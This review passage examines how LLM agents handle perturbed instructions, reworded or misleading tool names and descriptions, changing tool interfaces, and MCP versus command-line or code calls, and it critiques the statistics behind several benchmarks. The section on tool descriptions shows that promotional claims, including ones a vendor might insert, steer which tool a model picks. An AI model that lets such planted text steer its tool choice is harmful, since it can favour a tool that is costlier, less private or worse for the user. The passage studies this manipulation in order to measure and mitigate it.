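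The edits labeled "incorrect" vary widely in severity. Many are typos or capitalization errors, much like the Princeton paraphrases, because the instructions for writing the edits forbid changing any number, date or name that the answer depends on. Others are more harmful, such as a note that sends the agent to an internal policy document instead of earlier filings and leads it to the wrong legal conclusion. The irrelevant additions are long, often 300 words or more of backstory or unrelated instructions.

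The table gives each model's score before and after the changes, with the relative loss in brackets. APEX-Agents awards partial credit, so its scores are not strictly success rates. The capability index is a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
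| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
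| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the unaltered APEX tasks, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but fell 34 points behind it after the instructions changed.

The DeepSeek figure needs some caution. A 41-point fall over 300 altered runs is equivalent to 123 lost successes, but when the researchers collected every case in which this model passed the clean version of an APEX task and failed an altered one, they found only 10. Lost partial credit can lower a score without turning a pass into a fail, but it would have to account for nearly the whole drop. Without this model, the average loss on APEX would be 12.4 points instead of 15.3.

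Most clean scores appear to rest on one run of each of the 25 tasks, which gives a score near 86% a standard error of about 7 points. The 4.9-point loss of GPT-5.6-Sol could therefore easily be chance. The model's 34.0% on Toolathlon is also odd, because 25 or fewer pass-or-fail runs cannot produce that percentage. The researchers did not report a second set of clean runs, which would show how many tasks fail on another attempt even when nothing has changed.

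All ten models ran in Codex CLI, a coding agent made by OpenAI. Using one harness keeps the comparison simple, but this one may suit OpenAI's own model better than the others. Kimi-K3 is third on the capability index but had the lowest clean score on APEX, which suggests that something in the set-up didn't suit it. A different harness might also change how often a model asks the user questions, and in this test asking can let a model complete a task it would otherwise fail.

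### Which changes did the damage

Five of the models have separate scores for each kind of change. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. On APEX, the losses were spread more evenly. Changes to the written procedure hurt most, and irrelevant additions hurt more than missing or incorrect information. Irrelevant text doesn't change the task or its answer, so the loss it causes is fragility in the strict sense. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for more than four fifths of the five models' combined loss on APEX, so the pattern there may mostly reflect those two models.

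Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean version. In 27 of them, the model never wrote that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suggest in any of the 30 that the instructions or tools had changed. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. Because all 30 runs were failures, they can't show how often the model noticed a problem and recovered. Some may also have failed by chance rather than because of the alteration.

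Success rates also don't measure how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover. With Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after the changes, although the median stayed almost the same. A few runs with very high token use caused the increase.

*AgentPerturb* changes what an agent knows at the start but not the results its tools return. According to Xu and colleagues, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to both users' messages and tool results while keeping the tasks solvable. Adding noise to both matters because tool results are often an agent's best chance to correct a bad instruction. In the acquisition task, an agent could recover without the user's help because the slide deck was intact.

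### Requests spread over several turns

Users often supply the missing details later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Performance also fell on function calling, one of the six tasks, in which the model must turn a request into the right tool calls.

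When the researchers put all the pieces of an instruction into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore comes from receiving the instructions gradually, and little from the rewording needed to split them. Models given the pieces gradually tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep those assumptions when the real details arrived. Their best runs became only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Repeating all the details in a final message recovered part of the loss.

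The function-calling task checks the calls a model writes without running them. A real agent might get an error or unexpected result that reveals a wrong assumption, or it might cancel the wrong booking before the mistake comes to light. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the 39% is a poor guide to current ones. In τ-bench, the customer also gives details over several turns, and GPT-5.5 still completed about 80% of the tasks. But without a version of those tasks that puts everything in one message, we can't tell how much spreading the details over several turns lowered the success rate.

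### Whether capability removes the problem

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is robust by definition. But they argue that better accuracy removes these problems only when it is nearly perfect, and that current models are still far from that on realistic tasks. Two models with equal scores can also fail in very different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other unpredictably.

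In *AgentPerturb*, the three most capable models lost an average of 8% of their score on APEX and 17% on Toolathlon, compared with 27% and 35% for the other seven. This gives some support to the view that more capable models are more robust, but *AgentPerturb* reports no significant correlation between capability and robustness on either benchmark. The rank correlations, calculated from the paper's table, are about 0.3 for APEX and 0.4 for Toolathlon. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test was too small to detect a moderate relationship.

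In the Princeton results on GAIA, the rank correlation between the original score and the paraphrase ratio is also positive, at about 0.45 across the 15 models, with a p-value near 0.09. Since two separate studies show correlations in the same direction, stronger models probably do cope better on average.

The exceptions are large, though. The only model with a perfect paraphrase ratio on GAIA answered just 34% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index, but their recorded losses on APEX were 4.4% and 46.6%. GLM-5.2 was more robust than its predecessor on APEX but much less robust on Toolathlon. A developer who switches to a stronger model can't assume it will handle careless requests better in a particular application.

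Greater capability may also help more with some changes than with others. Reading past typos requires understanding language, whereas responding well to a missing fact depends partly on whether the model stops to ask, which training and the harness can encourage or discourage. *AgentPerturb* reports separate scores for each kind of change for only five models, which don't include GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5, so its results can't confirm or rule out this difference.

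## Rewritten tool names and descriptions

An agent's tool use also depends on how its tools are named and described. When two tools do the same job, adding a promotional sentence to one description can multiply how often a model picks that tool, though its calls are correct about as often as before. Rewording a description without changing its content makes little difference. Agents make more mistakes when several tools are similar, and even more when a tool's name is misleading.

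### Two tools for one calendar

Suppose the harness offers two versions of the calendar tool, with the same schema and the same code behind them:

```json
[
  {"name": "create_event1",
   "description": "Adds an event to the user's calendar."},
  {"name": "create_event2",
   "description": "Adds an event to the user's calendar. Preferred for this task."}
]
```

To book the half hour with Dana, the model has to choose a tool from the names, descriptions and schemas alone, without access to the code or the tools' past results. The extra sentence therefore works as an instruction, and the model will probably call `create_event2`. That is the right choice if the agent's developer wrote the sentence, but the model can't distinguish that case from one in which the tool's vendor wrote it to attract business.

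In large systems, the prompt may not include every tool's definition. A coding agent can have about 1,200 GitHub tools available (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*). Such a system usually searches the tools first and puts only the most relevant definitions in the prompt, so the model often has to choose among tools that look alike.

### Promotional claims

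Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description can influence this choice. They took 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. Each request came with the one tool it needed. The researchers added a copy of that tool with an edited description and ran each request twice, once with each tool listed first. They then counted how often a model called each tool with the right arguments.

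Using both orders was necessary because position alone has a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on sets of equivalent tools and found that the models either fixed on one provider or favoured tools listed earlier.

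The table shows how many times the models used the edited tool for each time they used the original. Where an edit had several versions, the table gives a range.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool, with advice to use it | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Name of a well-known company or person | 1.09–1.44 | 0.95–1.06 |
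| Number of users or GitHub stars | 1.11–1.29 | 0.98–1.02 |
| Longer description | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Professional or casual tone | 1.09–1.11 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Most effective edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, a ratio near 1 mostly means that the model kept choosing whichever tool came first. The largest ratios are imprecise because the original tool's share was only 6.2% of cases for both models. On a larger set of 658 requests, the combined edit gave a ratio of about 8 for GPT-4.1 and nearly 15 for Qwen2.5-7B.

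The conference version of *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compares 17 models, up from ten in the first version. All of the first ten used a tool more often when it was described as the best. On average, they used the tool described this way in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The difference was largest for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (87.2% to 0%), and much smaller for ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use (65.1% to 18.9%).

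Combining edits didn't always help. o4-mini used the tool with the combined edit only 45.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the other tool, so adding more promotion to the most effective claim removed most of its advantage. Claims of active maintenance worked mainly on OpenAI's models. Most of the ten models are small and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratios may not hold for current models.

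### A different choice is not a failed task

These large shifts hardly changed the share of requests that the models handled correctly. Choosing the other tool isn't a failure if either one will put the meeting in the calendar. GPT-4.1 called at least one of the tools correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical and in 80.6% with the combined edit. Qwen2.5-7B went from 76.7% to 75.6%. Both models have a robustness ratio of about 0.99, even though almost all use shifted to one of the two tools.

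The choice matters when the tools differ in price, privacy or quality. GPT-4.1 also sometimes called both tools, a problem that can't be seen in the scoring. When one description named Google as the developer, the model used the edited tool correctly in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5%. These add up to 113%, so it must have called both in at least 13% of cases, and probably in about a third, based on the overall success rate. A second call to a weather service would only waste money, but a second call to the calendar would book Dana twice.

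Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of each tool's past behaviour, from a trusted third party or from other agents. These records would also help with wrong descriptions, which Xu and colleagues found more harmful than adding or removing tools.

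Such errors occur in real software. *AgentRobustBench* cites a flight-search tool that was described as searching for direct flights but searched for flights with one stop. In another case, a log-search tool's definition gave "1h ago" as a default time. Agents sent that text, and the tool's parser rejected it.

### Reworded requests and larger toolkits

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested nine models on 200 tasks from BFCL to compare the effect of rewording a request with that of adding more tools. A language model paraphrased the requests, and one of the researchers found no change of meaning in a sample of 50. For the larger toolkits, language models wrote related requests and a tool to serve each one, which raised the average number of tools per task from 2.7 to 5.6.

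Rewording the requests lowered the models' scores by 8% to 19%, and larger toolkits lowered them by 1% to 8%. The average score fell from 94.3% to 80.6% with reworded requests and to 90.8% with larger toolkits. This average excludes Claude 3.5 Haiku because its printed scores don't match the percentages beside them.

Most of the loss from rewording probably comes from the scoring. When a request about humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL", the models entered the location as "Miami, FL". The benchmark marked these calls wrong because it accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL". Mismatched argument values like this made up 70% to 90% of the errors. If all of these values were acceptable, the drop of nearly 14 points would shrink to about 4 points or less. The researchers did not rescore the answers, so the true figure is unknown.

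They regard the errors with larger toolkits as genuine failures by the agents. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of the tool for a single team. This is a worse choice, but a working agent could still find the correct answer in the table. BFCL doesn't account for this because it checks only the call.

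With 200 tasks, a loss of one or two points for a single model could be chance, but every model's score fell. *AgentRobustBench* also tested adding tools with related purposes and found a larger average loss of 8.5 points across 21 models, ranging from 3.5 to 12.6. Many of these models are much smaller than those in the earlier study, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changes modelled on reported failures

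*AgentRobustBench*, also titled *RobustBench-TC*, ties each of its 22 changes to a bug report or a published study. In one report, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software froze. The benchmark applies the changes to 199 tasks that each need an immediate tool call. The table groups the changes and gives the average drop across the 21 models.

| Change | Average drop in points |
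|---|---|
| Typos, and reworded requests or descriptions | 2.7 |
| Added tools, similar or with the same name | 15.0 |
| Twin tools, some differing in stated cost or speed | 40.8 |
| An error message after the first call | 29.3 |

Paraphrased tool descriptions moved the models' scores by between −4.5 and +1.5 points, well within the sampling error. The tenfold shifts in the experiments with competing tools came from claims added to the descriptions, although the paper attributes those shifts to paraphrasing. When Faghih and colleagues changed only a description's tone, use of the tool changed by at most 11%.

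A paraphrase can still change the result of a single task. One user wanted to book a meeting with all the Tencent employees who were not travelling, and asked for only one tool call. The only useful tool listed an organisation's members. With the original description, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for tool use reasoned that it couldn't book the meeting but fetched the list as a first step, which the benchmark counts as correct. With the paraphrase, it reasoned that the tool couldn't filter people by travel and didn't call it. The model scored 63.8% overall with both sets of descriptions, so it must have gained as many tasks from the paraphrasing as it lost.

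The twin tools caused the largest drop. In most of these tasks, the user asks for a cheap or fast option and the descriptions state each tool's cost or response time. In some versions, the wrong tool has a suffix such as `_Budget` or `_Fast` in its name. The models often followed the name even when the description listed a higher cost. They averaged about 31% with a misleading suffix and 41% with a neutral one such as `_1`. Since they solved 66% of the original tasks, choosing between the twins at random would give about 33%. So most models made little use of the stated costs even when the name was neutral. There were two clear exceptions. The scores of o4-mini stayed between 55% and 61% with either kind of suffix, while Qwen3-32B scored above 60% with neutral suffixes but fell to 34% in one of the two tests with misleading ones. (The effect of the suffix is uncertain, because the paper's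 printed examples show a neutral suffix in both conditions.)

Part of the 41-point drop doesn't reflect failed tasks. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the tools include `country_info.capital` and an abbreviated twin, `cou_info.cap`. The model calls the tool with the full name and the right country, but the benchmark accepts only the abbreviated one. The paper calls this a bias towards familiar names, but the printed request gives no reason to prefer the abbreviation. No model scored above 22% on the two kinds of change that use abbreviated names. Excluding those two kinds, the average drop is about 31 points, and o4-mini's drop is 13 points instead of 33. These figures are approximate because the original score includes tasks from a source that the twin-tool tests leave out.

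The drop after error messages also depends on what counts as success. A model passes if it makes the correct call again and fails if it stops or asks the user for help. This criterion makes sense after a timeout, where o4-mini scored 62%. But after a message that its credentials were invalid or expired, where it scored 10%, asking the user may be better than repeating the call.

### Training on altered tools

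The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to handle such changes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,000 tasks using reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct calls. All the tasks had reworded text, added tools or twin tools, but none included error messages. They compared it with a public model that had the same training on unaltered tasks.

Both models solved about 64% of the unaltered test tasks. Training on altered tasks reduced the drop caused by twin tools from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The drop after error messages fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although this training included no error messages. The drop caused by added tools stayed at about 14 to 15 points.

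The model seems to do better after errors because it tries again more often. Failures in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while those with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. A user might not want all of these retries, since part of the gain came from repeating calls after a message about bad credentials.

A smaller experiment tested how well training on some changes carries over to others. Training on reworded text and added tools alone raised accuracy on twin tools from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including twin tools in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Most of the improvement therefore required training on the kind of change used in the test. The results come from one small model, and the paper does not establish whether the method works as well on larger ones.

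### The stage at which a call goes wrong

A wrong argument in the final call can result from an earlier mistake, such as confusing two similar tools and filling in the fields of the wrong one. A benchmark that scores only the outcome will record this as an argument error. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng and colleagues divide a call into choosing the tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments and interpreting the result. A program then traces each failure back to the earliest stage that could explain it. Human annotators agreed with the program's label for the original error in 81% of the 86 cases they could compare.

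When the researchers altered tool names or descriptions, 89% of the failures began with the choice of tool, and in about a third the final symptom differed from the original error. With reworded or confusing requests, 90% of failures began with the choice of tool. The problem was rarely a missing or malformed call.

More severe changes did more harm. The mildest replaced a name with another readable one, while the most severe used names that looked like internal codes or made neighbouring tools harder to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% with mild changes to 93.1% with severe ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 85.4%. Making tools resemble their neighbours was slightly more harmful on average than renaming them or making their descriptions vaguer.

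A small experiment supports the diagnosis for altered requests. The researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about the arguments on 30 of these tasks. It solved 21 both with and without the instruction, as expected if most of the failures began with choosing the wrong tool.

### Clearer text as a remedy

Because models rely heavily on names and descriptions, developers can also use them to prevent errors. When Zheng and colleagues added clear aliases beside altered tool names, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. If both runs used the same tasks, nine changed from fail to pass and none changed the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the aliases restored information that the researchers had removed, so the result shows that developers can easily repair an obscure name. It doesn't show that rewriting an already clear name would help as much.

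Developers have made similar fixes in working software. *AgentRobustBench* describes a document assistant that called a search tool when asked for a summary, until a developer edited the tool descriptions. In a database server with nine similar tools, the fix was to state when not to use each one. These reports don't include success rates before and after the change, but the fixes are consistent with the finding that most of these errors begin with the choice of tool.

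Adding detail to a description that already works may bring less benefit. MCP's guidance recommends including examples of use, and both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B chose tools with examples more often. But Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 made correct calls in 80.4% of cases when one tool had examples and 81.0% when neither did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.0% and 76.7%. The requests were simple and the original tool was still available, so examples might help more with complicated arguments. A developer who adds examples should check whether the agent completes more tasks, since it may just use the tool more often.

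## Changed interfaces and other protocols

After a developer has built an agent, the owners of its tools may rename arguments, add options, merge two tools into one or offer the same functions through another protocol. Renaming arguments does little harm if the agent receives the new definition, which fits the near-perfect scores on format changes in the Princeton study. Adding tools can do more harm. Switching between MCP-style calls and typed commands changed one model's success by 37 points in one environment, but neither style is better across models. Few experiments separate the effect of a protocol from the effect of its accompanying text.

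### Renamed arguments and added tools

Interface drift is a change in a tool's names, arguments or formats after someone has built an agent for it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested three changes that leave the tool's function the same: putting outdated examples or marketing language into descriptions, renaming or reordering arguments, and adding tools with overlapping descriptions. For example, the calendar tool's `minutes` argument might become `length_min` while an old example in the description still uses `minutes`.

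Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small and open. They tested it on 200 requests from BFCL and 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH, where the details of a request are scattered across a conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct calls on DICE-BENCH.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Arguments | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| One added tool | 75.7 | 71.0 |
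| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 |

The "before" scores come from repeated runs of the same test and differ by up to a point, so the first two losses could easily be noise. The added tool accounts for nearly all of the combined loss. However, each of these dialogues originally came with just one tool, so the model had to choose between tools only after the addition. The result may not apply to an agent that already has 20 tools and gets one more.

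On BFCL, 45 of the 200 calls went from right to wrong with heavier edits and three added tools. Of the 67 calls that went wrong across the two benchmarks, 65 broke the schema, often by leaving out the tool's name or a required argument. The other two were well formed but had a wrong value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the damage from added tools to confusion about which one to use, but the added text seems to have disrupted the writing of the call at least as much as the choice of tool.

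Software can detect calls like these, and the researchers built a repair step. A validator checks each call against the current definition. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the available tools. The model then receives its failed call with a list of the errors and rewrites it. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Running the same prompt again gave only 72.7% and 61.0%.

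About a third of the repaired calls on DICE-BENCH and a quarter on BFCL had also been wrong before the change, so part of the improvement is unrelated to drift. The repairs increased token use by 33% on DICE-BENCH and 47% on BFCL, where they also added about 3.5 seconds to the average request.

The repair also works better on some models than on others. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool, and the repair recovered one of its 11 lost calls. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points and regained 2.0.

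### New versions of real servers

Tools on MCP servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1% by the latest version. Many old versions no longer run, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write new ones for 123 servers with 1,272 tools. In each round, the model made one of 11 kinds of change and was instructed to keep the old functions working.

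Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, nine models scored lower and three weaker models scored slightly higher. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
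| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Each run started afresh with the current definitions, so the agents had no earlier definitions to adapt from, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as a failure to adapt. The tasks also favoured the original servers, because the researchers wrote them for those servers and kept only the ones that were solvable there.

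A check on real version histories gave a similar result. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with 50 older server versions and 7.56 with the current versions. Servers usually gain tools and longer descriptions over time, so added tools and text can't explain the lower score on older versions. Agents may do better on the version that the tasks were written for.

The type of change seemed to matter. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, adding a tool and revising the descriptions of neighbouring tools lowered them by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Merging one tool into another lowered scores by only 0.13, and replacing a tool or pruning its arguments made almost no difference. The ranking of these effects is more credible than their sizes. When a server had several changes, the researchers split the effect evenly among them, and the three strongest models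 lost only 0.8 points on average after five rounds.

The rewritten descriptions could add new advice, which may explain why they caused a loss when paraphrasing had only a small effect in *AgentRobustBench*. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city name and found them all. The new version's argument description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations, so it missed the other trains, even though searching by city name would still have worked.

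In *MCPEvol-Bench*, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35% among the three strongest models, while malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not rise significantly. In the drift study, by contrast, malformed calls caused most of Qwen3.5-9B's loss. The models in *MCPEvol-Bench* are much stronger, which probably explains the difference.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with three added modules on the most altered servers. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 with a reflection module, to 6.52 with a planning module and to 6.71 with a memory module, so the modules recovered between 28% and 47% of the loss. The researchers did not report the modules' effect on the original servers. If the modules raise scores there too, they improve the agent in general without making it less sensitive to change.

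### Linked versions of one shop

Adding tools doesn't always lower scores. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used ProEvolve, their system for generating linked versions of an environment, to build 50 series of online shops. Every series starts from the same shop, adds a capability such as payment in instalments, then adds shortcuts that do the work of several calls, and then removes some tools. ProEvolve updates the data and the remaining tools to match. The table gives the average percentage of steps each agent completed in a customer conversation.

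| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

Adding a capability raised the average by about 5 points, probably because Li and colleagues generated new tasks for each version, some of which used the new tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the tasks stayed the same and an added tool was mostly a distraction. All five models did worse after tools were removed than in the previous version. GPT-5's score fell by 32 points while its average number of calls rose from 14.9 to 20.6.

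Li and colleagues call these comparisons counterfactual, but each version has different tasks, which may account for part of any difference between versions. Giving agents records of their work in an earlier version usually reduced the number of calls but often also lowered success.

### Names that move from tool to tool

All these agents could read what each tool was for. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 28 system-administration tools with meaningless names such as `fn_efc8` and no descriptions, so an agent had to try a tool to learn what it did. Each episode consisted of five consecutive tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. The models completed 93% of episodes with ordinary names and 32% with meaningless ones. Most of this drop reflects missing information rather than fragility in the strict sense.

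In the next test, which is closer to interface drift, the researchers rotated the names of seven tools between tasks, so that each name called a different tool from the group. Average completion fell from 32% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18, but they needed many more actions. Gemini's successful episodes took 25 actions on average with ordinary names, 81 with meaningless names and 152 with meaningless names that also rotated.

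An agent can find a moved tool in fewer calls by using what it remembers about the old names. Suppose `fn_a` used to read files but now lists users. If the agent remembers that `fn_b` used to list users, it can infer that `fn_b` has changed too and try it next. If `fn_b` now tests a network connection, the agent tries the name that used to test connections, and so on. This finds the missing tool after at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, so the chance that at least one has moved is 1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4), or about 0.71, which gives an expected 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls per task.

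Moving the names actually added about 19 actions per later task for Gemini and 21 for Claude, four to five times the earlier figure. Toh and colleagues report higher ratios, 5.6 and 7.5, because they also count actions the models wasted when no names moved. Gemini followed the chain no more often than random choice would.

This result is weak evidence about ordinary software updates, which rarely rotate names among tools in a ring. Neither model had tried all 28 tools before the first rotation, so the chain was sometimes incomplete. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in a more realistic way. It had used `fn_fc40` to search for files. After that name moved to another tool, the calls returned empty results without an error, and the model kept calling `fn_fc40` with new search patterns.

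### One action in several notations

An agent can request the same calendar entry in several ways:

```
MCP-style call:  {"name": "create_event", "arguments":
                  {"title": "Dana", "start": "2026-12-10T10:00", "minutes": 30}}
Command line:    create-event --title Dana --start 2026-12-10T10:00 --minutes 30
Code:            create_event(title="Dana", start="2026-12-10T10:00", minutes=30)
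```

To compare the first two fairly, an experiment has to keep the available actions and the information about them the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) comes closest to this. Its software generates both versions from one list of actions, translates the model's output back into the same internal form and runs it with the same code. The versions differ in how they present actions and feedback and in how the model must write its actions. The table gives the command-line score first and the MCP-style score second for ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a text game about school science).

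| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

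The command line did better in ten of the 18 pairs and the MCP style in eight. The typical gap is about 4 points, which is within sampling error for tests of this size. The 37-point gap for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld is far too large to be sampling error, but the same model did slightly better with the MCP style on WebShop. Without the 37-point gap, the average difference between the styles is half a point. A developer can't predict from these results which style will suit a given model, and most of the models tested are small or old.

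Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, compared MCP with the command line in real coding agents. Five models in seven harnesses had to find an issue on GitHub, patch a file, open a pull request and report a file count. The agents had either GitHub's MCP server, with 44 tools, or a shell and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Three of 19 runs failed with each interface, and in a set of repeated runs, 25 of 29 succeeded with each.

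Input token use varied far more than success. In 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. The harness had a larger and more consistent effect. With no MCP server attached to any harness, the one that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

This comparison also changes how the agent learns about its tools, because the MCP server supplies descriptions of them, whereas the model has to know `gh` from training or read its help text. Four harnesses sent all 44 MCP tool definitions with every request. A fifth, Hermes, let the model fetch them when needed, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens. But Hermes also used fewer tokens than most of the others without MCP, so fetching on demand may not be the main reason for the difference.

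### Code and missing return formats

When an agent writes code, one program can call several tools and pass data between them without putting every intermediate result in the model's context. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares code with JSON calls on BFCL for 14 models released over 20 months. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, according to *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026). *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares ordinary MCP calls with code on ten of the same servers, so the tools stay the same but how often the model sees a result before its next step changes.

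That difference makes documentation more important. An agent that makes one call at a time can read the result and find the new event's number under `event_id`, but an agent that writes a program in advance has to use the right field name before it sees any result. *Beyond Plain MCP* reports that stating the format of the results changed success with code by up to 40 points for some agents and made no such difference for others. If a test left out this information, failures caused by incomplete documentation could be mistaken for a weakness of using code.

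Other comparisons change even more things at once. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), most agents that controlled a computer through its screen became more accurate when they also had MCP tools. But the tools also gave them new ways to do the task, so the gain doesn't show that MCP is a better format than others.

### Plain text instead of structured calls

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, removed the structured tool call. The model first reasons about the user's message, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple parser runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step writes the reply. They compared this with the same models' built-in tool calling, using the same tool descriptions.

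The researchers compared structured tool calls with plain text in ten models, using 16 customer-service messages and 16 mental-health messages. They used two versions of each prompt and ran each combination five times, for 6,400 trials across both methods. A trial passed only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain text. The average gain was 26.1 percentage points for open models and 10.6 for closed ones. GPT-5 rose from 85.9% to 92.2%.

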